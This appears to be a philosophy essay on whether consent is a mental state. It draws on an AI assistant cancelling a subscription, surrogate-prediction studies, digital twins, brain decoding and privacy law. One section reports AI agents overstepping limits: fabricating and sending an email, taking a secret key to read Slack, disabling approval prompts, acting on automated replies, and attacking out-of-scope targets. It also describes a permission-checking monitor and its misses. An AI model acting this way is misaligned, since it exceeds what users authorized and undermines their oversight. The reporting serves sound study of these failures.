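The upper threshold doesn't depend on how much Jane would gain from the cancellation. If she is willing, she gets that benefit whether or not the assistant asks, so not asking saves only the burden of the question. In general, the assistant should act without asking only if the probability that she is unwilling is smaller than the burden of asking divided by the harm of a mistake. If nobody could reach Jane, cancelling would be better than leaving the subscription alone if the probability that she is willing were above about 0.91.

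Making an action easy to undo also lowers the threshold. If the newspaper let Jane restore her subscription with one click, the harm of a mistake might fall from 100 to 5, and the assistant could act at any credence above 0.8. But the assistant still wouldn't have her permission. If she learns of the cancellation on Tuesday and lets it stand, she has at most forgiven it, since on Renzo's account nobody can consent to what has already happened.

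### What the calculation leaves out

*p* is the credence that Jane *has* waived her objection. The easiest mistake is to use the probability that she would say yes if asked. A company might have a model that predicts with 99.5% confidence that she would, and conclude that its assistant may go ahead. But if only one in five of the people who would say yes has ever thought about it, *p* is about 0.2, and cancelling without asking has an expected value of −78.

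Asking is better in this case than the simple formula suggests, because the formula assumes that a question only reveals what Jane had already decided. Many people don't decide until they are asked. If she is almost certain to say yes, asking is worth nearly 9, even though she probably hasn't consented yet. Asking turns hypothetical consent into actual consent, which better prediction cannot do.

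A more basic objection is that Jane's right shouldn't be weighed against benefits like an ordinary harm. If a large enough benefit could always justify acting without her consent, the right would give her little control over her own affairs. The calculation above partly avoids this problem, because the benefit cancels out when acting is compared with asking first. But it still lets the company violate her right one time in 200 to spare her some small interruptions, and she may not have agreed to that tradeoff. Keiser would add that taking the risk can itself wrong her.

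But a rule against taking any chance would be too strict for a mental-state theorist, because *W* isn't certain even if Jane says yes, as Bolinger objected in the case of the surgeon. The theorist has to accept some probability of *W* below certainty as enough, and can reasonably set that threshold higher than a comparison of harms would.

Jane can also give permission in advance. If she tells the assistant that it may cancel anything she hasn't used for six months, one decision covers dozens of cancellations, just as one decision about the lawn covered many crossings. The assistant only has to ask her once. Her answer is also a sign the assistant can check, so mental-state and behavioural theorists can both agree that she has consented, as long as she means what she says.

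### The same inference about 10,000 people

Companies rarely design an assistant for one person. Suppose 10,000 people use this one, each with a subscription it might cancel, and 3,000 of them have silently waived their objection to its cancelling. The company builds a detector that flags 90% of the people who have waived (its *sensitivity*) and passes over 95% of those who haven't (its *specificity*).

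| | Has waived | Has not waived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 350 | 3,050 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 6,650 | 6,950 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

If the assistant cancels for everyone flagged, the mental-state view implies that the company wrongs 350 of the 3,050 people flagged, or 11.5%. A behavioural theorist will say it wrongs all 3,050, unless some of them did something that counts as permission. The two sides therefore disagree about the other 2,700, whose consent is secret.

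A flag gives the assistant a credence of only 0.885, even though the detector looks accurate. That is well below 0.99, and also below the threshold for someone who can't be asked. With the earlier values, cancelling for all the flagged users produces 27,000 of benefit and 35,000 of harm, a net loss of 8,000. Asking the flagged users first produces a net gain of 23,950. Asking all 10,000 users produces a net gain of 20,000, because most of the questions are wasted. The detector is therefore useful for choosing whom to ask, but not as a substitute for asking. Cancelling without asking would be the better choice only if the detector's specificity rose to about 99.6%.

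The results also depend on how common secret consent is. If only 300 of the 10,000 had waived their right, the same detector would flag 270 of them and 485 people who hadn't, so 64% of the cancellations would violate somebody's right. Secret consent is rarer on Hurd's account than on Westen's, so a company would have to choose between the two accounts before it could calculate how many people it would wrong by relying on the detector.

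Someone who acts once on a strong hunch can say that he reasonably believed he had permission. The company can say the same about each flagged user, but it also knows that about 350 of its cancellations will be violations. Knowing this doesn't settle whether the company is culpable, because a delivery firm also knows that its vans will eventually hit somebody. Unlike the delivery firm, though, the company can prevent nearly all of its mistakes by sending a message first.

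It would also be hard to measure such a detector's accuracy. The company would need to know which users had already waived their objections when the assistant acted. It could ask them, but some would decide only when asked, and others would misremember when they had decided.

### How well people predict each other's choices

The closest evidence is about how well people predict what others would choose, which bears on hypothetical consent. Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would want, so researchers have tested how well relatives can tell. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies. The researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined emergencies, and separately asked the person who would decide for each patient to guess the answers. The studies covered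 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, and over 90% of the scenarios involved treatment that the patient needed to stay alive. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the guesses were right 68% of the time in what appears to be the same analysis. People whom the patients had chosen did no better than relatives whom the law would appoint.

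Surrogates can score high without knowing what a patient wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested about 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on four imagined stroke scenarios and found that they agreed 76.5% of the time. In the scenario about a clot-dissolving drug, they agreed in 96% of cases, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have done slightly better. *Kappa*, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.18 for the drug. It was −0.02 for one of the two scenarios about joining a clinical trial, where patients were more divided.

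Knowing someone well doesn't reliably help in judging what they want. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of these studies, which had 50 pairs, people who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, which is about older couples, cites research in which such discussions made no significant difference to accuracy and only made people less likely to answer that they didn't know. If that is right, the discussions made people more confident without improving their knowledge, and an assistant that has read thousands of Jane's emails could have the same problem.

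The studies also show that relatives may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. The article on life stories cites a survey in which 78% of those who decided for a patient paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Someone who chooses what is good for Jane may be kind to her, but he isn't reporting what she decided.

### Programs that predict what a patient would want

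Some researchers have proposed replacing or assisting these guesses with *patient preference predictors*, algorithms that estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor, because they had decided based on what was best for the patient. Recurring worries included hospitals using predictors to deny expensive care and predictions being biased against minority groups. Participants also thought that the person deciding, not the patient's preferences, should determine the treatment.

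The objection to Jane's assistant applies here too. Even a perfect prediction would show only what the patient would choose, so a doctor who follows it may be acting well but is not acting on the patient's consent.

That objection isn't decisive in a hospital, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient. The alternative is to rely on relatives, who are right about two-thirds of the time, so if the predictor does better, the doctor has a good reason to use it. As with Katya and the porch, the emergency helps to justify the act. But Jane is awake and has a telephone, so the assistant can ask her, and this justification doesn't apply. The closer comparison is with a patient who, while she is well, authorises her doctors to follow the predictor if she can't speak. She has made a real decision to use the predictor, even though she hasn't considered every treatment it might recommend. The interview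 study mentions earlier research in which patients strongly supported predictors, but this general support doesn't mean that a particular patient has authorised their use.

### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers questions as that person would. If a twin of Jane could answer for her reliably, the assistant might ask it instead of interrupting her.

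*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins' answers with those of the people they represented. Detailed information about each person significantly improved the predictions. The researchers also checked, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers had twins who gave higher answers. They found a modest correlation, which they compare to the one between height and intelligence. It was higher than the 0.145 for simpler personas and the 0.001 for random answers. A perfect correlation would be 1.

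Another study of twins reports a much higher correlation, but it used a different calculation, comparing each person's answers across all the questions with her twin's. A twin can score well on this test by giving the answers most people would give. If nearly everyone likes free delivery and dislikes hidden fees, a twin that answers that way will match almost anybody, just as the person who always guesses "yes" will match most stroke patients. But the assistant has to identify how Jane differs from other people who complain about the price of a newspaper.

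*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates these kinds of success. It gives four models seven combinations of information about each person, then compares their answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire with the person's own. It scores how many answers a twin gets right, how well it reproduces a person's pattern of answers, and whether the twins' personality scores correspond to the people's. A company that reported only how many answers its twins got right could make them look more personal than they are.

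These tests cover opinions and personality, so they don't measure how often a twin would be right about whether a person permits something. But they suggest that a credence of 0.99 about a particular person's answer will be hard to justify unless nearly everyone gives the same answer.

### Agents that presumed permission

AI companies have begun to measure something close to the subscription case. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands or sending messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the problem in the company's coding agent, calls an agent "overeager" when it understands the user's goal and tries to help but does more than the user would approve. In one incident from the company's records, a user asked an agent to cancel a job on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked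 the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The user might not have meant that job, which could have belonged to somebody else.

An agent can also treat permission for one act as permission for another. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, Anthropic describes tasks that it had deliberately made impossible. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the user's inbox, the model sometimes wrote one itself, using invented information, and sent it. It often worked around obstacles in this way, even when its instructions discouraged it. A user who wants a particular message forwarded hasn't agreed to have a different one sent.

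OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. The company measured how often its models made transactions that the user hadn't authorised, with and without a written policy that told them when to stop and get approval:

| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
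| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made the tests difficult on purpose, so these aren't the rates ordinary users should expect. But the large drop for the older model shows that an explicit rule about asking can greatly reduce unauthorised transactions. The newer model made fewer of them even without the policy, but still made some with it.

In another test, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce a new final response while another model simulated the software it used. Automated monitoring flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI says misconduct in coding happens mostly because models are overeager and treat anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden as allowed. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why she was getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from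 a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. In another case, Astra set up a recurring agent and turned off the setting that would have made that agent ask before each action.

OpenAI counted misconduct as serious if a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect it and would strongly object. This test of hypothetical objection is a sensible way to find the worst cases, but it doesn't measure how often users had consented, since a reasonable user may tolerate many things that the actual user never permitted. Neither company's figures separate users who had secretly waived their objections from those who hadn't. On the mental-state view, some of the recorded violations might therefore have wronged nobody, though there is no reason to think this is true of many.

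The card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of the cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and some of its reasoning shows that it recognised them as automated. A person who asked Jane for permission and then acted before she replied would not be respecting her decision. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might behave differently outside one.

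Agents seem to do better when a user states her limits than when they have to infer them. OpenAI tested an always-on version of Astra by changing its task or its permissions halfway through. The agent passed 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. The four it failed involved some ambiguity about what it was allowed to do. In a related test, the agent worked through a series of tasks with different limits, which it often had to infer from business records and earlier decisions. The share of runs with a moderate violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten.

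### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's remedy is a second model that checks Claude Code's riskier actions before they happen. Its rule is close to a behavioural one. The checking model must decide whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action would serve her goal. Anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised "until the user says otherwise". The checking model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to accept that the user had "implicitly approved" something earlier.

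In 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the check missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checking model had identified the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program, and the model treated this as consent to overwriting the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate. Even when a rule depends on an observable sign, someone must still interpret what the sign covers. This is easier than working out what a silent person has decided, but these systems haven't solved it.

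Asking the user every time, the obvious alternative to inferring willingness, may not work well. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code (2026)* reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers with none of their own work at stake may be less careful than real users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the automatic check. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people stop reading the requests.

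This affects the earlier calculation, which assumed that Jane answers truthfully. If the 350 flagged users who hadn't waived their objections refused only 13.6% of the time, asking all 3,050 would produce a net loss of 6,290 instead of a gain of 23,950. The company would then do better to leave every subscription alone, and better still to ask rarely and clearly. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, which suggests that they paid more attention when a question covered a whole piece of work.

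The two views also disagree about a careless click. Suppose the assistant does ask Jane about cancelling her newspaper, but it is her sixtieth question that afternoon and she approves it without reading. Bolinger would probably say the assistant may cancel, because Jane has done what ordinarily counts as permission, provided the company hadn't made refusing too burdensome. On Alexander's account, Jane hasn't given up any objection to losing her newspaper, because she doesn't know she was asked about it, so the company violates her right by cancelling it even though it has a record of her approval.

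## Whether the view permits reading minds

Jane's careless click gave the company a record of her approval but, on Alexander's account, not her permission. On the mental-state view, permission is in her mind, but it doesn't follow that other people may look for it there. The company might decide to read her mind instead of asking her questions, and if the view allowed this, that would be a serious objection to it.

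Suppose Jane writes in her diary that Jim may swim, then locks the diary in her desk. Jim is still not allowed to break open the desk to find out what she decided. Manson rejects the mental-state view but faces the same question, because on his theory a note can give permission before anyone reads it. Presumably he would not let Jim search Jane's house for such a note.

Some ways of finding out what a person has decided violate rights that have nothing to do with her decision. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) discuss a man who injects someone with a substance without her consent, and suggest that he wrongs her because piercing her skin infringes her right to bodily integrity. A surgeon who implanted electrodes in Jane's brain to learn whether she was willing would infringe the same right. The calculation about her newspaper avoided this problem because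 she had already given the assistant access to her email. If the assistant had broken into her account, getting the evidence would have wronged her, whatever it showed.

### Consent to being read

Now suppose that Jim has a device that can read Jane's decisions from across the fence without touching her. Assume for the moment that she has a right not to have her mind read, so he needs her consent to use it. On the mental-state view, she can give this consent silently too:

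| What Jane has silently decided | Jim reads her mind | Jim then swims |
|---|---|---|
| He may do both | No wrong | No wrong |
| He may swim but not read her mind | Wrong | No wrong |
| He may read her mind but not swim | No wrong | Wrong |
| He may do neither | Wrong | Wrong |

Jane's decision to let Jim swim in her pool doesn't cover his use of the device, any more than it covered a barbecue. Many people who would share a pool would not want a neighbour to read their minds. If Jane is one of them, Jim wrongs her by reading hers. He then learns that he may swim, and does her no further wrong by swimming.

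Jim can't know whether Jane consents to the mind-reading device until he has used it. If it shows that she had already decided to let him, he did her no wrong, but he was still culpable when he switched it on. Checking with another device first wouldn't help, because he would need her consent to use that one as well. Jim therefore can't get the evidence he needs before he acts, but Jane can still secretly consent, since she can decide before he looks.

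Jim can escape the circle by asking her whether he may read her mind. But if he can ask that, he can ask about the pool instead, and he doesn't need the device. The device would be useful only if she couldn't answer or he had reason to doubt her answer.

### Whether there is a right to mental privacy

So far we have assumed that Jane has a right not to have her mind read. *Neurotechnological Applications and the Protection of Mental Privacy* (López-Silva, Wajnerman-Paz and Molnar-Gabor, 2024) defines mental privacy as people's control over who can access their brain data and what others can learn from it about their minds. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has a moral right to mental privacy.

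Ryberg (2016), in *Neuroscience, Mind Reading and Mental Privacy*, starts from the fact that people read each other's minds all the time. They infer from a face or a tone of voice that someone is bored or lying, often against her wishes, and nobody thinks they violate her rights. Anyone who believes in a right against brain scans therefore has to say what makes scans different. Ryberg considers four answers and rejects them all:

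- **Scans are more direct.** But a scan also reaches the mind indirectly, through machines and theories about the brain.
- **Scans are more reliable.** But brain-based lie detectors make many mistakes, while someone who has just watched a woman eat a biscuit knows she is lying when she denies it.
- **People can't control what a scan shows.** But they can't stop themselves blushing either, and they can ruin many scans by moving their tongues.
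- **Scans reveal more.** But any limit would be arbitrary. It would be odd if two minutes of mind reading were permissible and two and a half were not.

The last reply doesn't settle the matter, because many rights have vague limits. Nobody can say exactly how loud a neighbour's music must be before it wrongs the people next door, but it can clearly be too loud. The reply about control is weakest in a case like Jane's. Ryberg mentions that a person might lose all influence over the result if the reading happened in secret, but he doesn't examine that possibility in detail. Jim's device reads minds in secret. Jane can look away from a nosy neighbour or keep a straight face, but she can't protect herself from a device she doesn't know about.

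Persson and Savulescu (2022), in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, argue more generally that acquiring information is something that happens to a person, not something he does. Someone who comes across a naked person lying in the street can't help seeing her body. Since only actions can violate rights, learning a fact about her can't violate her rights. But how he learns it can violate her rights, and so can what he does with it afterwards. If he goes on staring, he may wrong her, because staring is an action. They also imagine beings who learn everything about people from a passing glance into their eyes. These beings would violate no rights just by glancing.

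Even if Persson and Savulescu are right, they haven't shown that Jim did nothing wrong. He learned Jane's decision by pointing a device at her and switching it on, which is much closer to staring at her than to glancing up from his garden. They offer no general account of which ways of getting information are wrong, so someone could accept their argument and still think it wrong to scan a neighbour secretly.

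The case for a right to mental privacy is strongest if privacy is a matter of control. In *Is mind-reading an intrusion?*, Bumbăcea describes a colleague who watches your eyes for a few seconds each morning and can tell you are still thinking about a cactus the office got rid of three weeks ago. She hasn't touched you or opened your post. But if people have a right to control how important information about them spreads, she may have violated it. Bumbăcea compares her to a judge who receives a list of someone's phone calls as evidence and uses it to work out irrelevant details of the caller's private life.

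This account could forbid too much, such as wondering how a friend feels without first asking permission. Bumbăcea suggests that people give up some of their right by taking part in social life. A mental-state theorist can't easily agree, because most people go to the office without having decided anything about this. Saying they consented would be a fiction, like the hockey player's consent to a cross-check. A better answer is that the right never covered ordinary guesses based on what people show each other. It could still cover a secret scan, because the scan reveals what Jane has kept to herself.

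### Whether Jane can silently give it up

The mental-state theorist could apply the same argument to a right to mental privacy. If Jane can silently waive her claim over the pool, it is hard to see why she couldn't silently waive her claim over her thoughts. This sounds shocking, but a man who read her mind without asking would still be culpable, as Jim was in the original story.

In practice, such a reader would very rarely have permission. Few people have ever considered whether a particular neighbour or company may read their minds, so few can have given up an objection to it.

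If Jane has decided that Jim may look, he isn't learning anything she wanted to keep from him, even though mental privacy is meant to give people control over what others find out and she has no control over a reader she doesn't know about. A better objection is about decisions she hasn't finished making. She may want to make up her mind about the pool and then sleep on it before she tells him. On the mental-state view, Jim has permission as soon as she decides, and his device lets him use it immediately, so she loses time she could have used to reconsider. Secret consent, which does people little harm while it stays secret, would do them more if others could watch for it.

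Jane also loses the chance to tell him her thoughts herself. Bumbăcea notes that people share their thoughts as a way of inviting others into their lives, which is possible only if the others don't already know them. This is a reason not to read Jane's mind even if doing so violates no right.

### Devices that read inner speech

No device can yet do what Jim's does, but researchers can decode some of the words that people say silently. They use *brain-computer interfaces*, which record brain activity and turn it into commands or text. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, two people with paralysis silently spoke six real words and two invented ones. A computer identified the word correctly 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

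In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people who had lost clear speech or all speech through a stroke or motor neurone disease and had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them imagined saying whole sentences that the researchers showed them, and a computer system turned these into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, its word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and 54%.

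Kunz and colleagues then tested whether they could decode inner speech that they hadn't asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the participants counted. But when participants thought freely about, say, a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, with no complete, intelligible sentences.

Even a perfect record of someone's inner speech wouldn't be a record of her consent. Jane might say "yes, he can swim" in her head to hear how it sounds, or while remembering what she told another neighbour last year. She might also decide to let Jim swim without putting it into words. Inner speech is evidence of a decision, as ordinary speech is, though people usually choose what they say aloud more carefully. Mistakes in reading minds can matter too. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that mental privacy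 may be under threat even when the data don't support an inference about someone's mind, if people wrongly think they do and make decisions about her as a result.

The experiments also show why the scope of a person's consent matters. Most speech interfaces decode what people physically *try* to say. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* describes evidence that imagined speech largely bypasses the parts of the brain that control speaking, which suggests that an interface for attempted speech would not decode private thoughts. But Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance. A user who agrees to have her attempted words appear on a screen hasn't agreed to have her inner speech decoded. In tests on recorded data, the researchers largely solved the problem by training the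 software to treat inner speech as silence.

### A password in the head

For people who do want to use inner speech, Kunz and colleagues tested a different protection. The system decodes nothing until the user imagines saying a keyword. In live tests with one participant, it correctly detected whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time.

The patient imagines the keyword so that the system will recognise it and start decoding. Although she makes no sound and moves no muscle, her consent isn't secret, because she is using the keyword to send a message, as another patient might use a blink. The keyword can also occur without a decision to start, or the decision without the keyword. The system stays locked if she decides to start but forgets the keyword, and it may unlock against her will if she thinks of the keyword while telling herself not to use it. On the mental-state view,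 the keyword is good evidence that she has decided. A behavioural theorist can say that imagining it is the act that gives permission, but then "outward behaviour" has to include brain activity that a person produces for a machine to detect.

The system must monitor her brain constantly to notice the keyword, so it is already reading her before she can use the keyword to consent. The permission for this monitoring comes from an ordinary agreement, the informed consent that all four participants gave before they joined the trial.

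### The person who cannot communicate

Hurd's severely disabled woman can't give any such agreement in advance. A 33-year-old man in the 2025 study comes close to her condition. He can't speak or move his limbs and needs a ventilator to breathe, but he can still communicate with his eyes. He didn't test the system that decoded sentences, though the researchers could distinguish some words when he imagined them or tried to say them.

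They also found that his brain activity when he tried to say a word differed from his brain activity when he only imagined saying it, although he made no sound or movement in either case. This is relevant to Tadros's claim that consent requires an attempt to communicate. Someone who can't move might still try to say yes, and a device might one day distinguish trying to say yes from thinking about saying it. If the woman in Hurd's example tried to say yes, Tadros could say that she had consented, provided she thought she had some chance of succeeding.

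Doctors may not know that a patient who can't move or speak is conscious and could be asked for consent. Abakcus' *The Science of Mind Reading* describes an experiment in Liège in 2009, when the neuroscientist Martin Monti and his colleagues scanned a young man who was reportedly in a vegetative state. He hadn't spoken since a motorcycle accident five years earlier. Monti and his adviser, Adrian Owen, believed that a person could be conscious even if he couldn't move or blink. If a patient like this can follow instructions to imagine one thing for yes and another for no, he can communicate, and both sides in the dispute can accept that he is able to consent. His doctors would still need to check that he understood the question, since a single yes shows very little about competence.

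However, he can't give permission for the first scan, because he can't answer until somebody has scanned him. As with the neighbour's porch in the hurricane, the emergency justifies the scan better than secret consent does, since a harmless scan could end his isolation. Once he can answer, the doctors should ask whether he wants them to continue.

The mental-state view and Dougherty's view disagree only if the scan picks up something the person scanned wasn't trying to communicate. Suppose it shows that the woman in Hurd's example has decided to let her old friend hold her hand, though she doesn't know anyone can find out. On the mental-state view, her friend has both permission and good evidence of it. Dougherty would still want her to do something others could observe. The mental-state theorist has the more humane answer here. But now that her doctors have a way to reach her, they can also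 ask her, and she could say how long she wants him to stay.

### What language models infer from ordinary text

Most attempts to read Jane's mind wouldn't involve her brain. Language models, for example, can guess private facts about people from what they write. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) explains that they do this by combining weak clues from across a text, so removing names and addresses may not prevent it. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models infer attributes such as age, location and gender from people's online writing. Openly available models were right about half the time, which would be far better than chance for the town where someone lives, though not for gender. The researchers' defence, which disguises revealing passages and makes models refuse to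 guess, reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Models with greater general ability may be better at indirect inference. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which such models inferred more from images. It also reports earlier experiments in which anonymising text gave people only limited protection. Researchers have paid the problem fairly little attention. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed was about indirect inference.

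These results don't show that models can detect secret consent. A person's age and home town are stable facts that affect much of what she writes, while a private decision to let someone do something may affect none of it. The results do raise the question of whether a company needs permission to try to detect such consent.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues that it doesn't. According to his *Inference Principle*, someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. So a person who waives her right to privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from that information.

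Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, considers an actress who puts her DNA and her name online but wants to keep her rare genetic disorder private. On Mainz's principle, a stranger who works out from the DNA that she has the disorder doesn't violate her right. But she never gave up her objection to his finding out, so on Alexander's account of waiver, she has waived nothing about the disorder. A mental-state theorist who agrees with Mainz therefore needs another explanation, perhaps that she forfeited her right by being careless or never had a right against inferences.

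The mental-state view weakens a company's claim that people consented to having their posts analysed. A company that says "she posted it, so she agreed to our analysing it" treats her act as consent, whatever she had in mind. Alexander would ask what she had decided. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson discuss Radar, an app that the charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted the writer's followers. People who tweeted about a bad night had let their followers read about it, but few can have decided to let software look for suicidal thoughts in what they wrote.

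### What the law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Jane's unspoken decision would therefore not be consent under the regulation, though companies may sometimes process data on other grounds. The EU's AI Act also limits systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices. It forbids employers and schools to use such systems to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

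In the United States, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have passed laws on neural data. Mathews (2025), in *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*, says that all four cover information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system, typically with a device. KFF Health News reports that Colorado and Montana require express consent before a business collects or uses this data, and separate consent, or a chance to opt out, before it shares the data with anyone else. According to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), Connecticut generally forbids businesses to process the data unless doing so is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents. More states were considering bills in early 2026, and Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that some, in Illinois and Vermont, would let individuals sue.

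These state laws protect data recorded from Jane's brain better than they protect her thoughts. Montana's excludes non-neural information that a business derives from the physical effects of brain activity. It would cover a headset that recorded Jane's brain while she thought about her newspaper, but not a program that guessed the same thoughts from her emails, though more general privacy laws might cover the program. If states protect neural data because it reveals what people think, it is hard to justify treating the headset and the program so differently.

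A mental-state theorist can support all these requirements for express consent and still hold that consent is a state of mind. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this point about affirmative-consent rules at universities. If consent is an attitude, such rules require more than morality does, but they may still be a sensible way to avoid serious mistakes. Ferzan explained in much the same way why the law requires an act of abandonment. On this view, a company that processed Jane's data after she had silently agreed would break the law without violating her moral right.

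The circularity of consent to being read gives her another reason to support these rules. If a company could defend itself in court by proving that Jane was inwardly willing, it would have an incentive to collect evidence about her thoughts. A law that recognises only an outward sign removes that incentive, because nothing the company found in her mind could help it. Bolinger's theory has the same advantage in morality. Dougherty's theory has less of this advantage, because a surgeon who had heard Arnold say yes might still want to scan him to check that he meant it.

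The European definition is closer to Dougherty's theory than it first appears. It requires an indication of the person's *wishes*, which suggests that a click that doesn't reflect a wish isn't enough. It doesn't specify whether imagining a keyword for a machine to detect counts as a clear affirmative action. A court would have good reason to decide that it does for someone who can't speak or move.
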